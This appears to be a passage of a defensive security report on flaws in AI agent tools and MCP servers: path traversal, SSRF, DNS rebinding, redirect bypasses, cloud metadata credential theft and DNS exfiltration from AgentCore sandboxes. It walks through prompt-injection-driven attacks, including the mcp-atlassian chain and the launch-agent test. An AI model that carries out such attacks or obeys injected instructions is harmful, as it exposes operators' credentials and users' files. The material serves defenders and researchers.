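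Node.js, which runs the filesystem server, has no convenient equivalent. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* advises Node developers to acknowledge the limitation and combine input checks with operating system restrictions. Comments in Go's source code warn that even os.Root cannot guarantee confinement when a Go program runs on JavaScript. The agent project OpenClaw has published a Node library, *fs-safe*, meant to refuse swapped links as well as ordinary traversal. File-system isolation can address the remaining risk by keeping sensitive files out of the tool's reach.

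### An identifier that becomes part of a path

Developers can only check a path if they realise they are building one. The server lanhu-mcp has a tool for managing a project's messages that takes a web address. The server extracts a project ID from the address and adds the ID to a file path. Its developer expected the ID to be a number, but the code accepted any text, so an ID containing parent-directory components could lead to a file outside the messages folder.

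The flaw resembles MITRE's example of the unchecked checksum. One line of code that accepts only digits would have prevented it, but the tool's schema accepted any string.

Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP, their automated testing system, to find the flaw, and needed five rounds of prompts to exploit it. The agent also treated the ID as a number, so when a prompt gave it a bare traversal sequence instead, it corrected the address to use an ordinary number. It passed the sequence on unchanged only when the sequence was part of an otherwise normal address. These corrections would stop some careless attacks, but they also make the flaw harder to find, because a tester who tries one suspicious value may see it replaced and conclude that the server is safe.

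### What reading and writing give an attacker

A tool that reads outside its directory mostly leaks secrets. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* lists typical targets on a developer's machine, including SSH private keys, AWS credentials, saved Git passwords and application settings files that contain API keys. After repairing the tool, the owner still has to replace any key that may have leaked.

Writing to a file outside the directory can be worse than reading one, because computers run certain files automatically. An attacker who can overwrite one of these files only has to wait for the machine or its user to trigger it.

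| What the attacker writes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| A startup file for the command line | The next time the user opens a terminal |
| A macOS launch agent, which names a program to start | The next time the user logs in |
| A scheduled job | At the time it specifies |
| An entry in the list of keys allowed to log in through SSH | As soon as the attacker can connect |

As a test, Beber created a link in the folder that the server wrongly accepted. The link pointed to a launch agent file, and he had Claude write that file's contents through it. The Calculator application opened at the next login. An attacker could have named any other program, which would run with the user's privileges, or with full control of the machine if the server ran as root, the administrator account.

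The Ansible Lightspeed flaw, CVE-2026-44192, also let attackers turn file writes into code execution. Ansible automates computer setup, and Lightspeed's MCP server is part of an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Through prompt injection, an attacker could make the server write files to any folder the user was allowed to change. The attacker's code ran later, when the user built an Ansible execution environment, the packaged software in which Ansible runs its jobs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44192* rates the flaw "Moderate", with a severity score of 6.6 out of 10.

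That rating reflects several conditions. The attack works only if the user takes part, and the server can write only where the user can. The flaw also affects only the editor extension, not the packages that Red Hat ships for its automation platform. But Ansible developers routinely build execution environments, so an attacker who planted a file might not have to wait long for a build. The conversation with the agent could be over by then, and nothing would obviously connect it to the build.

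Developers should think about what is inside the permitted directory as well as what is outside it. An agent that is allowed to write to a whole software project can change the project's build scripts without any path traversal, and the developer may later run those scripts.

### An attack that combines a path and a URL

In February 2026, Pluto Security reported two flaws in mcp-atlassian, an unofficial server that connects agents to Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's products for tracking tasks and sharing documents. People had downloaded the server more than 4 million times.

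The first flaw, CVE-2026-27825, was in a tool that downloads attachments from Confluence. The tool accepted any destination path and wrote the attachment there without validating the path. The upload tools would read any file on the machine and send it to the Atlassian site. The tool's documentation invited the caller to give a full path.

Operators normally set the address of that site in the server's configuration, but CVE-2026-27826 let a request to the server override it with a header, an extra line of information sent with the request. The server used the new address without checking it, which made it vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF).

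An attacker could combine the two if the operator had made the server available over HTTP. In that mode it accepted connections from the whole network by default and did not ask for a login. Pluto Security describes an attack in which someone on the same network, perhaps in a café or an airport, takes these steps:

1. The attacker connects to the server and gives their own machine as the address of the Atlassian site.
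2. They call the upload tool with the path of a private key, and the server sends the key to their machine.
3. They call the download tool, and the server fetches a file from their machine and writes it over the user's command-line startup file.
4. The user opens a terminal, which runs the attacker's code.

This attack doesn't involve a model, so a model's refusal can't stop it. The redirected address also makes the path flaws much easier to exploit. Without it, a stolen file would go to the company's own Atlassian site, where the attacker may have no account, and the attacker would have to get a malicious attachment onto that site before the server could download it.

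The two-request attack that Pluto Security describes in its summary lets anyone on the local network run code as root only if the server runs as root, as it often does inside a container, and the operator has chosen the HTTP mode. The firm had not seen anyone exploit the flaws when it published its account.

Version 0.17.0, released on February 24, checks both the address and the download path. The new path function resolves links and compares whole path components, so it avoids the errors in the filesystem server's original check. Its default base directory is the folder the server was started in. If that is the user's home directory, the command-line startup file is still inside the allowed directory, so an operator should use a separate folder for downloads.

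## How does a URL tool end up requesting an internal address?

A URL tool can connect to an internal address even if its code checks every URL, because the text of a URL does not determine where the connection goes. The owner of a host name can point it at a different IP address at any time, and the server that answers can redirect the tool to another URL. The code therefore has to check the IP address each time it is about to connect.

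### The stages of a fetch

When an agent fetches a news article, the tool goes through six stages, and something can go wrong at each of them.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the code should check |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Splits the URL into a scheme, host, port and path | That the checking code and the connecting code read the same host |
| Check the scheme | Decides how to retrieve the content | That the scheme is http or https, unless the tool is meant to open files |
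| Resolve | Looks up the host name and gets one or more IP addresses | That every address is public |
| Connect | Opens a connection to one of those addresses | That it is an address the code has just checked |
| Redirect | Requests a new URL if the server responds with one | That the new URL passes all the checks above |
| Return | Passes the content to the model | That the content is not too large and that errors do not describe the internal network |

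Some tools check only a URL's scheme and syntax. A tool called get-html-skeleton fetched any URL that began with http or https and had valid syntax. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) records that the code did not check the host name or the IP address it resolved to. A caller could therefore send a request to the cloud metadata service and read the response, including the machine's credentials. According to a VulnCheck advisory, the tool belonged to an MCP server from Apify, a web-scraping company, and Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security discovered the flaw. Apify removed the tool in version 0.9.12.

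A syntax check helps by rejecting file:// addresses and malformed input, but it doesn't block the address of an internal control panel, which is a valid URL.

### One address in several notations

An IP address is a number that can be written in several ways. A blocklist that compares text misses any notation it doesn't list, which is how Mindgard got past The Librarian's refusal to fetch localhost. Code should instead convert the address to a number and check whether it falls in a forbidden range.

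The conversion is harder with IPv6, the newer, longer address format, because an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address. The MCP server auth-fetch-mcp, which fetches pages that require a login, had trouble with such addresses. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026), it did not check addresses at first, so a caller could read internal pages or save them to disk. The maintainer then added a check that blocked private and loopback addresses.

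The new check missed the loopback address when it was written as an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) explains that the code searched for the IPv4 part as four decimal numbers, but the URL parser had already rewritten it in hexadecimal (base 16), so the check let the request through. The flaw worked with the server's default settings. The record is inconsistent about whether version 3.0.1 contains the repair, so 3.0.2 or later is the safer choice. GCVE's *GHSA-56c3-vfp2-5qqj* (2026) lists a very similar flaw in n8n-mcp, a server for the automation tool n8n.

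In another server, mcp-fetch, the code that checked a URL and the code that requested it handled IPv6 addresses differently. URLs put these addresses in square brackets. The checking code left the brackets on, so it did not recognise the address and looked it up as a host name. The lookup returned no addresses, and the code therefore treated the destination as safe. The HTTP client, the library that makes the request, then removed the brackets and connected, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026).

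### Names that lead to internal addresses

Anyone who owns a domain can point a name in it at a private address. Companies do this for legitimate reasons, such as giving an internal wiki a memorable name. An attacker can do the same with a name that looks like an ordinary website, so the tool has to look up the name before it can check whether the address is private.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, left out this step in the code that fetches URLs mentioned in a message. The project already had a correct check in another file, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* recommends using the same pattern, which tests every address the lookup returns. If a name has both a public and a private address, a check of only the public one could approve the name while the HTTP client connects to the private one.

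The code should also refuse the request if the lookup fails. The fetch tool in CodeWhale, a coding agent, continued after a failed lookup because its developers assumed the request would fail too. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* describes how an attacker who ran a domain's name server could make the first lookup fail and a later one return an internal address.

### An address that changes after the check

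A tool that looks up the name and checks every address returned can still connect to an address it didn't check. This happens if the tool then gives the HTTP client the original URL, because the client looks up the name again. An attacker who controls the name server can return a different address the second time. Security researchers call this DNS rebinding.

Suppose an agent's tool runs on a company network where the internal wiki is at 10.0.0.8. Text on a web page leads the agent to fetch a recipe from recipes.example.com, a domain name that an attacker controls.

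1. The tool looks up the name. The attacker's name server returns 203.0.113.10, which stands for a public address in this example, with an instruction not to store the answer.
2. The tool finds that the address is public and approves the URL.
3. The tool passes the URL to its HTTP client, with the host name still in it.
4. The client looks up the name again, and the name server now returns 10.0.0.8.
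5. The client connects to the wiki, and the tool returns the wiki's page to the agent.

The check in step 2 was correct, but the tool discarded the address it had checked. Checking the name again just before step 3 would not help, because the client would still do its own lookup. The tool has to connect to the address it checked, 203.0.113.10. It can still send the name recipes.example.com with the request to identify the site to the web server. If the attacker changes the name's address after the check, that connection is unaffected.

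This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the swapped folder in the previous section, but the attacker needs only a domain and a name server, not access to the machine.

The repair to mcp-atlassian had this flaw. Version 0.17.0 looked up the host and checked its addresses, but the checking function returned only whether the host had passed, and the code that made the request looked up the name again. OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) describes a test that ran the real checking function with two simulated lookups. The first returned a public address, which passed, and the second returned the metadata service's address. The test did not attack a running server, which would have required a name server that changed its answer at the right moment. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.22.0.

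That timing makes the attack less reliable, but an attacker can usually try again. A similar flaw in an agent's web_fetch tool sometimes took several attempts to exploit, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858*. The tool checked each URL and then opened it in a headless browser (one that software controls without a window), which did its own lookup. A developer cannot easily fix this by giving the browser one checked address, because the browser also loads images and scripts from other hosts. One solution is to send all the browser's traffic through a proxy that checks each connection.

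The proxy looks up the name, so it also has to check the address. The Python library *ssrfguard* connects only to addresses it has checked, and according to its documentation on PyPI, it refuses to work through a proxy for this reason. The usual design of these checks is also at fault, according to the documentation. A function that takes a URL and returns only a URL or a verdict gives the next piece of code no address to connect to, so that code has to look up the name again.

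The gap between checking a URL and using it can be much longer than a fraction of a second. IBM's ContextForge, a gateway that connects agents to tools, checked a tool's URL only when a user registered the tool. A user with few privileges could register a harmless address and point its hostname at an internal machine weeks later, without precise timing. IBM (2026) fixed the flaw in version 1.0.7 and rated its severity at 7.7 out of 10.

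### Redirects

A web server can respond with a new URL instead of a page. Websites use these redirects when a page moves or when a visitor asks for the http version of an https site, and most HTTP clients follow them automatically. If a tool checks only the first URL, an attacker can get past the check without controlling a name server, by supplying a public URL that redirects to an internal address.

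OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had this flaw in its code for downloading marketplace plugins. The code followed redirects without checking where they led, so a remote attacker could send the download request to an internal server, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41297* (2026). The maintainers rated the severity as medium and fixed the code in version 2026.3.31 (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-33864 · Openclaw+1 · Openclaw*, 2026). The flaw was outside the tool the agent uses to read web pages, so prompting the agent to open a malicious page would not have been enough to exploit it. A developer who protects only that tool can easily overlook plugin downloads, attachments and other code that fetches URLs.

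The usual solution is to turn off automatic redirects and have the tool follow each one itself, repeating all the checks. A stricter option is to refuse redirects. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, does this in a function that fetches documents for its authentication code. The function also accepts only https addresses and limits the response size. Refusing redirects suits a program that knows exactly which document it needs, but a general browsing tool that did this would fail on shortened links and on many pages that have moved.

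### Pydantic AI's repaired check

Pydantic AI's repair is a good model because it covers the lookup, the connection and the redirects together. The flaw let users submit messages whose attachments pointed to internal addresses. An early version of the repaired code, which Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has published, works as follows:

1. It rejects any scheme other than http or https.
2. It looks up the host name and collects every address the lookup returns.
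3. It refuses the request if any of those addresses is in a blocked range.
4. It connects to the first checked address, while still sending the original host name and checking the site's https certificate against it.
5. If the server responds with a redirect, it returns to step 1 with the new URL. It gives up after ten redirects.

The blocked ranges cover much more than the three kinds of local address most developers know. In the table, the number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so 127.0.0.0/8 means every address that begins with 127.

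| Kind of address | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1/128 |
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | fc00::/7 |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 |
| Shared by an internet provider's customers | 100.64.0.0/10 | |
| Reserved for "this network" | 0.0.0.0/8 | |
| Able to contain an IPv4 address | | 2002::/16 |

Some applications have to download files from their own internal network. Their developers can turn off the range check for a particular URL with the allow-local setting. According to OSV, the library was still supposed to block three metadata addresses: AWS's IPv6 address, Alibaba Cloud's address, and the address that AWS, Google and Microsoft share.

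That promise failed twice. The code converted addresses to numbers before comparing them with the ranges, but it compared the metadata addresses as text. With allow-local on, only the text comparison remained, and an IPv6 address containing the metadata service's IPv4 address got past it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2982* (2026) lists version 1.99.0, which the project released in May, as the fix. That version decoded three kinds of IPv6 address that can contain an IPv4 address. In June the maintainers disclosed that several other kinds still got past the check, and version 1.102.0 decodes all the standard ones, according to Corgea's *pydantic-ai*.

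Few applications were at risk from either bypass, because a developer had to turn on allow-local for a URL that an outsider could influence, and the library's own chat interfaces never did so. The second bypass also needed a network that carries less common kinds of address, which an ordinary cloud machine doesn't have. Still, the maintainers needed three releases to block an address they had known about from the start. A developer who uses a maintained library gets such fixes by updating it, but someone who copied the February code into their own tool would have to notice the advisories.

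### Allowlists and blocklists

The ranges above are a blocklist, which permits any address it omits. If an allowlist of approved hosts omits one that the tool needs, the tool refuses a legitimate request, and somebody will probably complain. An allowlist suits a tool with only a few known destinations, such as the exchange-rate program mentioned earlier. The PyPI page for ssrfguard describes a list of permitted hosts as the strongest control the library offers.

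Developers can get allowlists wrong too. Another tool in Apify's server was meant to fetch only Apify's documentation, but it only checked whether the URL started with the text of an approved address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) reports that an attacker could pass the check by using a host in their own domain whose name began with the approved one. The attacker could then show the model any web content, including a prompt injection. Parsing the URL and comparing the whole host name prevents this. The filesystem server had the same prefix-matching flaw with neighbouring folders.

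An approved hostname can also lead to an internal address, because its owner can change where it points and the site can redirect elsewhere. A tool with an allowlist should still check addresses and redirects, unless the operator has deliberately approved an internal service.

An allowlist can do more harm than good for an agent that browses the open web. Suppose a user asks which nearby clinics are open on Sunday. The search results lead to a dozen small websites that no operator would have listed, so the agent can't open any of them. The operator could ask the user to approve each new site, but someone who has to approve twelve sites for one question will soon approve them without looking. The operator could also keep adding popular sites, but some of those let anyone publish a page. Bishop Fox recommends allowlists for MCP servers in general, but for tools that fetch public pages, its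 minimum recommendation is to block internal addresses over both IPv4 and IPv6.

A blocklist of internal addresses doesn't stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server. An attacker could use a prompt injection to get the agent to request a page there with a customer's phone number in the URL, and the blocklist would allow the request because the address is public. An operator might therefore give the agent that browses the web no private data, and let a separate agent that has the data request only a short list of approved addresses.

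### The dispute over MarkItDown

Researchers and Microsoft disagree about whether a tool for local use needs such restrictions at all. The dispute concerns MarkItDown, the document converter that can open both web pages and local files. Microsoft's description of the package, which Socket's *markitdown-mcp* reproduces, states openly that its one tool accepts any http, https, file or data URI. (URI is a general term for addresses that includes web URLs and file locations.)

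BlueRock, the security company that found the lack of restrictions described earlier, argues that it is a vulnerability because anyone who can call the tool, whether a user, an agent or an attacker, can reach any web or file resource available to the server. Its main example was a server on an EC2 machine that still allowed the older metadata service, which needs no session token. According to The Hacker News, BlueRock recommended blocking private addresses and using an allowlist, and estimated that 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers were likely to have similar flaws.

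Microsoft replied that the scenario did not create significant risk for its customers. A spokesperson said it "requires a user to deliberately employ the feature" outside its intended design, according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud*.

Another company, OX Security, had reported a related problem to Microsoft in December 2025. It ran the server in HTTP mode, which lets other programs on the same machine connect to it, and used the tool to read a local file. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* calls this a local privilege escalation, because a malicious program could read files with the server's privileges. Microsoft rejected the report, calling the behaviour "working as designed." It pointed out that the server has only the privileges of the user who starts it, that the documentation warns about the lack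 of a login, and that by default the server accepts connections only from the same machine.

Microsoft's argument is strong against OX Security's scenario. A malicious program running under the user's own account can usually open the user's files without the server. By default, the server also communicates only with the program that launched it, so other programs can't connect to it. OX Security's finding matters when the malicious program has fewer privileges than the server, for example if it belongs to another user of a shared computer or runs in a sandbox that blocks file access but allows local connections.

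The argument is weaker against BlueRock's scenario. Microsoft assumed that a user would have to misuse the tool deliberately, but in an agent the model chooses the URI, possibly after reading a stranger's document, which is an obvious use for a document converter. In its instructions, as copied in Glama's *markitdown-mcp*, Microsoft says the package is for local use with "local trusted agents." An agent can follow a prompt injection even if its developer is trustworthy, so an operator who trusts the developer may wrongly think this condition is met.

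A MarkItDown server that accepts only local connections can still reach the metadata service if it runs on a cloud machine, because the restriction limits who can call the server but not where the server can connect. The limit on callers can also fail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) warns that the MCP project's Python kit did not turn on protection against DNS rebinding by default for local HTTP servers. Without that protection, a malicious website can point its own domain name at a visitor's machine and use the visitor's browser to send requests to a server there. The warning covers servers built with the kit in general, not MarkItDown specifically.

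OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws* accuses maintainers who give such answers of shifting responsibility for security onto users. Microsoft could take on more of that responsibility for MarkItDown without making the tool much less useful. It could block internal web addresses by default and let operators turn the block off, as Pydantic AI does. The tool would still convert local files and public pages. Restricting file access would need a separate setting, such as a list of permitted folders. Until Microsoft makes these changes, operators can run the server under an account that can read only the documents it needs.

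### Requests whose response stays hidden

MarkItDown returns whatever it fetches, so an attacker who can read the agent's output may be able to read an internal page. This differs from a blind SSRF, in which the server makes the request but the attacker never sees the response.

AgentScope, a framework for building agents, had a blind SSRF in its image and audio tools. One tool takes an image's URL and asks OpenAI's API to create a variation of the image. The tool fetched any web address the model supplied, including internal ones. Eric-f (2026), in *AgentScope <= 1.0.18 Server-Side Request Forgery (CWE-918)*, reported that when the address led to a metadata service, the tool sent the response to OpenAI's API, which rejected it because it was not an image. The attacker got an error message instead of the credentials. Any credentials in the response had still left the operator's network, however,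 so the operator should replace them.

Error messages can reveal a lot about an internal network. Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604* explains that an attacker can compare the errors for different addresses:

| What the attacker sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Connection refused | A machine is there, but nothing accepts connections on that port |
| Timeout | No machine is there, or a firewall discarded the request |
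| Invalid image format | A service answered |

The attacker can work out which internal services exist by repeating the request with other addresses and ports. Some of those services carry out an action when they receive a simple web request. In TicketOracle, for example, a request deleted a user even though the response was empty.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6604* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.5 out of 10 on the newer scoring system. It also states that AgentScope's maintainers did not respond when the reporter contacted them. A second AgentScope flaw, in the code that prepares audio and other attachments for the model, had the same missing check but was not blind. The fetched content went back to the attacker in encoded form, according to Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6605*. A developer therefore cannot rely on a flaw staying blind, because a later change to how the application handles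 the response could expose the fetched content.

The application may also store the response. Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots, had an SSRF flaw that affected applications using one of its database options. The Hacker News reports that the server fetched the address an attacker supplied and stored the response. Chainlit fixed the flaw in December 2025.

A tool can make blind requests less informative by returning the same short error for every failure and writing the details to a log that only the operator can read. This makes ordinary faults harder for users to diagnose, and differences in response time can still show whether a machine answered. Hiding error details also doesn't stop a request that deletes a record, which the tool can prevent only by refusing to connect.

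## What does a cloud metadata request reveal, and when do session tokens stop it?

Some cloud metadata services answer any request, so a URL tool that reaches one can obtain credentials. Others answer only requests that contain a particular header or a session token, which a simple URL tool cannot send. If an attacker obtains credentials, the harm depends on what the agent's execution role is allowed to do.

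### What each provider returns

Apart from credentials, the metadata services of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure mostly return ordinary configuration, such as the machine's name, region and network addresses, which can help an attacker map the internal network. The credentials are more useful, and their form varies by provider.

On AWS, a caller first asks which role the machine has and then requests that role's credentials by name, according to *Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints*. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the role's name in advance.

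Google's metadata service returns an access token for the machine's service account, an identity that programs use. It also lists the account's access scopes, which limit the Google services where the token works. Azure calls the equivalent identity a managed identity. A caller on Azure has to name the service it wants to use, such as file storage, and gets a token for that service alone. This barely slows an attacker, who can request another token for each service.

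| Service | Credential | Usual lifetime | What the request must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, version 1 (IMDSv1) | Two keys and a token for the machine's role | About 6 hours | Nothing beyond the address |
| AWS, version 2 (IMDSv2) | The same | About 6 hours | A session token that the caller requested beforehand |
| Google Cloud | Access token for a service account | About 1 hour | The header "Metadata-Flavor: Google" |
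| Microsoft Azure | Access token for a managed identity, for one service | About 24 hours | The header "Metadata: true" |

Giving credentials a short lifetime offers limited protection. An attacker who can still use the URL tool can fetch new credentials when the old ones expire, and a program can copy a lot of files in an hour.

Although the headers that Google and Microsoft require are public, they stop attacks through the many SSRF flaws that let an attacker choose a request's address but not its headers. Both providers also reject requests that contain X-Forwarded-For, a header that many proxies add to record where a request came from. An outsider who finds a badly configured proxy on a cloud machine therefore can't simply use it to reach the metadata service.

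None of these requirements identifies the program that sends the request. Microsoft's optional Metadata Security Protocol does. A small program on the machine intercepts each request, checks which process and user sent it, and signs the requests that the operator's rules allow. An operator could use it to let a backup script get credentials while refusing an agent's URL tool on the same machine.

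### The Capital One breach

Before November 2019, a request to AWS's metadata service needed only its address. In March of that year, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, got into the cloud systems of the bank Capital One through a misconfigured web application firewall, a server that inspects web traffic before passing it on. Thompson used the firewall server to request its role's credentials from the metadata service.

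The role had permission to list the bank's storage folders and read their contents. Thompson copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. The firewall had little need for access to credit card applications, so a narrower role would have prevented most of the harm even if Thompson had obtained the same credentials.

Capital One disclosed the breach in July 2019. AWS released IMDSv2 that November, describing it as added protection against open firewalls, misconfigured proxies and SSRF. AWS kept version 1 available because existing programs depended on it.

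### How IMDSv2 works

Web requests have a method, which states what the caller wants to do. Opening a page uses the GET method. The PUT method normally stores something at an address, and simple URL tools rarely offer it. A program that uses IMDSv2 goes through these steps:

1. It sends a PUT request to the service's token address, with a header that gives the token's lifetime in seconds. The lifetime can be anything from one second to six hours.
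2. The service refuses the request if it contains the X-Forwarded-For header. Otherwise it responds with a session token.
3. The network packets carrying this response have a hop limit, which is often 1. Each router they pass through lowers the limit by one, and a router discards any packet whose limit reaches zero.
4. The program sends a GET request for the metadata it wants, with the session token in a second header.
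5. The service checks that the token is valid on this instance and has not expired, then returns the metadata. If the token is missing or invalid, the service returns an error.

The session token and the role's credentials expire separately. A session token that lasts one minute is enough to obtain credentials that work for hours. Shortening the session token's lifetime therefore limits how long a leaked token is useful, but not how long stolen credentials last.

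The hop limit matters most to agents that run in containers. Traffic from a container to the metadata service usually passes through a virtual network, which adds a hop. With a limit of 1, the response in step 3 never reaches the container, so no tool inside it can obtain a session token. But if the harness in that container needs the role itself, for example to call a model hosted on AWS, its developer will raise the limit to 2, and every tool in the container can then obtain a token too. A container that shares the host machine's network has no extra hop, so the limit doesn't protect it.

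These steps help only if the operator requires session tokens, because AWS also lets operators make them optional. If they are optional, an attacker can leave out the token and get the same credentials through version 1. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that access on modern EC2 machines usually defaults to version 2, but that version 1 is not disabled by default.

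### Which tools can get past a token

Requiring a session token blocks callers that can't send the kinds of request needed to get and use one. Whether an agent's tool can meet this requirement depends on how much of the request the model controls. The table assumes that the machine has a role attached and that nothing else blocks the connection.

| Tool | Nothing required (IMDSv1) | Fixed header required (Google, Azure) | Session token required (IMDSv2) |
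|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fetch, where the model chooses only the URL | Returns credentials | Refused | Refused |
| Fetch with a method and headers that the model chooses | Returns credentials | Returns credentials | Returns credentials |
| Code execution | Returns credentials | Returns credentials | Returns credentials |

A plain fetch sends a GET request, which is all that IMDSv1 needs. Google's and Azure's services refuse the request because the tool doesn't add the header they require. IMDSv2 refuses it because the tool can't send the PUT request that gets a session token, or attach the token to the GET request that follows. A developer whose agent only reads web pages can therefore get a lot of protection just by requiring IMDSv2, even if the tool's address check has a flaw.

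Many general web tools let the model set the method and headers, because an agent needs them to use other companies' services. The model can then add a fixed header in one call. IMDSv2 takes two calls, because the model has to copy the token from the first result into the second request, but agents routinely use one tool's result in the next call. A tool that let the model set headers but only allowed the GET method would be enough for Google's and Azure's services, but not for IMDSv2.

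An attacker who can run code on the machine can make any request that a legitimate program can. AWS's programming libraries request a session token automatically, so the attacker may not have to write code to get one.

A browser tool can belong in the first row or the second, depending on what the attacker controls. A web page open in the browser cannot normally send a PUT request to the metadata service, because browsers block such requests to another site unless that site allows them. An attacker who controls the browser's automation interface can change requests after they leave the page, when that rule no longer applies. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by the security company BeyondTrust, describes obtaining credentials this way from a browser that AWS hosts for agents, even though session tokens were required. The attack requires access to the automation interface, so a prompt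 injection that only makes the agent open a link would not be enough.

### Metadata without tokens in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the managed service affected by the forged tool calls described earlier, became generally available in October 2025. By then AWS had offered IMDSv2 on EC2 for almost six years, but AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without a session token.

In AgentCore, Runtime hosts the agent's own program, Code Interpreter runs code that a model has usually just written, and Browser runs a web browser. Each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates it from other sessions. Inside the microVM, the microVM Metadata Service (MMDS) supplies the execution role's credentials at the usual metadata address. MMDS versions 1 and 2 differ in the same way as the two versions on EC2.

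Unit 42 found that a plain GET request to this service returned the role's credentials, so an SSRF flaw in an agent on AgentCore Runtime could expose them to an outsider. For Code Interpreter, Unit 42 did not consider the missing token requirement a vulnerability in itself, because the tool exists to run arbitrary code, which can request a token anyway. This agrees with the bottom row of the table.

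The security firm Zenity independently found the same weakness. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* reports that the firm's researchers reached the metadata service by sending one prompt to a public agent. They obtained the agent's cloud identity and its container image, the packaged software that the agent runs from. SC Media, citing The Register, reports that Zenity told AWS in December 2025.

| Date | Event |
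|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Unit 42 reports its findings to AWS |
| December 2025 | Zenity reports its findings to AWS |
| February 14, 2026 | AWS makes session tokens compulsory for newly deployed agents |
| April 7, 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings on the metadata service |
| June 30, 2026 | AWS begins rejecting calls to any agent runtime that does not require tokens |
| September 2026 | AWS deals with the excessive role permissions that Zenity reported |

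Accounts of the February change differ. SC Media reports that AgentCore used only the token-based version by that month. Unit 42's timeline states that AWS made that version the default for new agents and provided a way to turn off version 1 on older ones. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* supports Unit 42's account because it says that the service has, since June 30, rejected calls to any runtime whose owner has not made tokens mandatory. AWS would not have needed this rule if every agent had required tokens since February. Agents deployed before February 14 therefore remained exposed for up to four and a half more months, unless their owners changed the setting.

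Under the June rule, an old agent stops accepting new calls if its owner does nothing, whereas before June it would have kept running with the weaker service. The owner can fix this by changing one setting, which, according to AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, makes the microVM accept only version 2 requests. AWS probably left the change to owners because old programs that request credentials without a token would otherwise have failed with no obvious cause. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, a rule for checking cloud settings, rates failure to require version 2 as a medium risk.

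The rule applies to agent runtimes. For Code Interpreter and Browser, Unit 42 reports that both versions of the metadata service became available by default, except that new tools in accounts that had never used AgentCore got only version 2. Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tested a newly created interpreter in April. The metadata service refused a request without a token, but it issued a token on request, and code inside the interpreter could then use that token.

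### Credentials inside a sandbox

Code Interpreter's sandbox mode could reach Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, and use the execution role there, although AWS had described the mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access." Complete isolation would have kept stolen credentials inside the sandbox. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* points out that the role might also have permissions for AWS services that the sandbox blocks. Those permissions are useless inside the sandbox, but an attacker who copied the credentials out could use them.

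Unit 42 found a way to send data out of the sandbox, which blocked ordinary connections but still looked up public host names in the domain name system (DNS). Code could put a small piece of data into a host name and look it up, and whoever ran the name server for that domain would receive the data. The responses could carry instructions back in. AWS then changed its documentation to list S3 access and DNS lookups as allowed in sandbox mode, and recommended a different mode, attached to the customer's own private network, for customers who need complete isolation.

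By late April, sandbox mode no longer resolved domain names outside AWS, at least in the Frankfurt region, where Gebala tested it. The private-network mode that AWS had recommended still resolved them until Gebala added a DNS firewall. Sandbox mode could still connect to S3, and Gebala noted that an attacker might be able to write stolen credentials to their own S3 bucket if the role allowed it, but did not test this.

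### Package names that became commands

Two flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026 show how an attacker can move from the table's safer rows to the bottom one. Both were in install_packages, a function in AWS's Python development kit for AgentCore. The function takes Python package names from an application, builds an installation command and runs it in a Code Interpreter session.

The function checked each package name against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS warned in *CVE-2026-12530* (June 17, 2026) that a crafted name could add options to the installation command. One option could make the installer fetch packages from an attacker's server, and another could expose files in the sandbox. BeyondTrust found that a name could also make the sandbox run a shell command, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its researchers used such a command to read the temporary credentials of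 the interpreter's role.

AWS replaced the blocklist with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too. Python package names can include optional extras in square brackets, and the new rule did not restrict the brackets' contents tightly enough. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), published on July 23, lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected.

A session token could not prevent either theft. The attacker's command ran inside the microVM, where it could request a token and attach it to the next request just as the interpreter's own software does. The microVM isolated the command from other sessions, but the credentials were already inside it, so the attacker didn't need to break out to get them.

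An application was at risk only if it ran a vulnerable version of the kit, it used a custom interpreter with an execution role attached, and an attacker could influence a package name. That influence could come through a user's request, a document the agent read, or a dependency list in a stranger's software project. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on the older of two scoring systems and 8.4 on the newer.

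The flaws matter when an application controls the code that Code Interpreter runs and accepts only package names from outsiders. For example, a data-analysis service might run its own fixed scripts but let a customer name an extra charting library. Its developer would reasonably think of that name as a small choice, much as lanhu-mcp's developer thought of a project ID as a number. If an application already lets an outsider submit any code to an interpreter with a role, the flaws give that outsider almost nothing new, since they can already run commands there.

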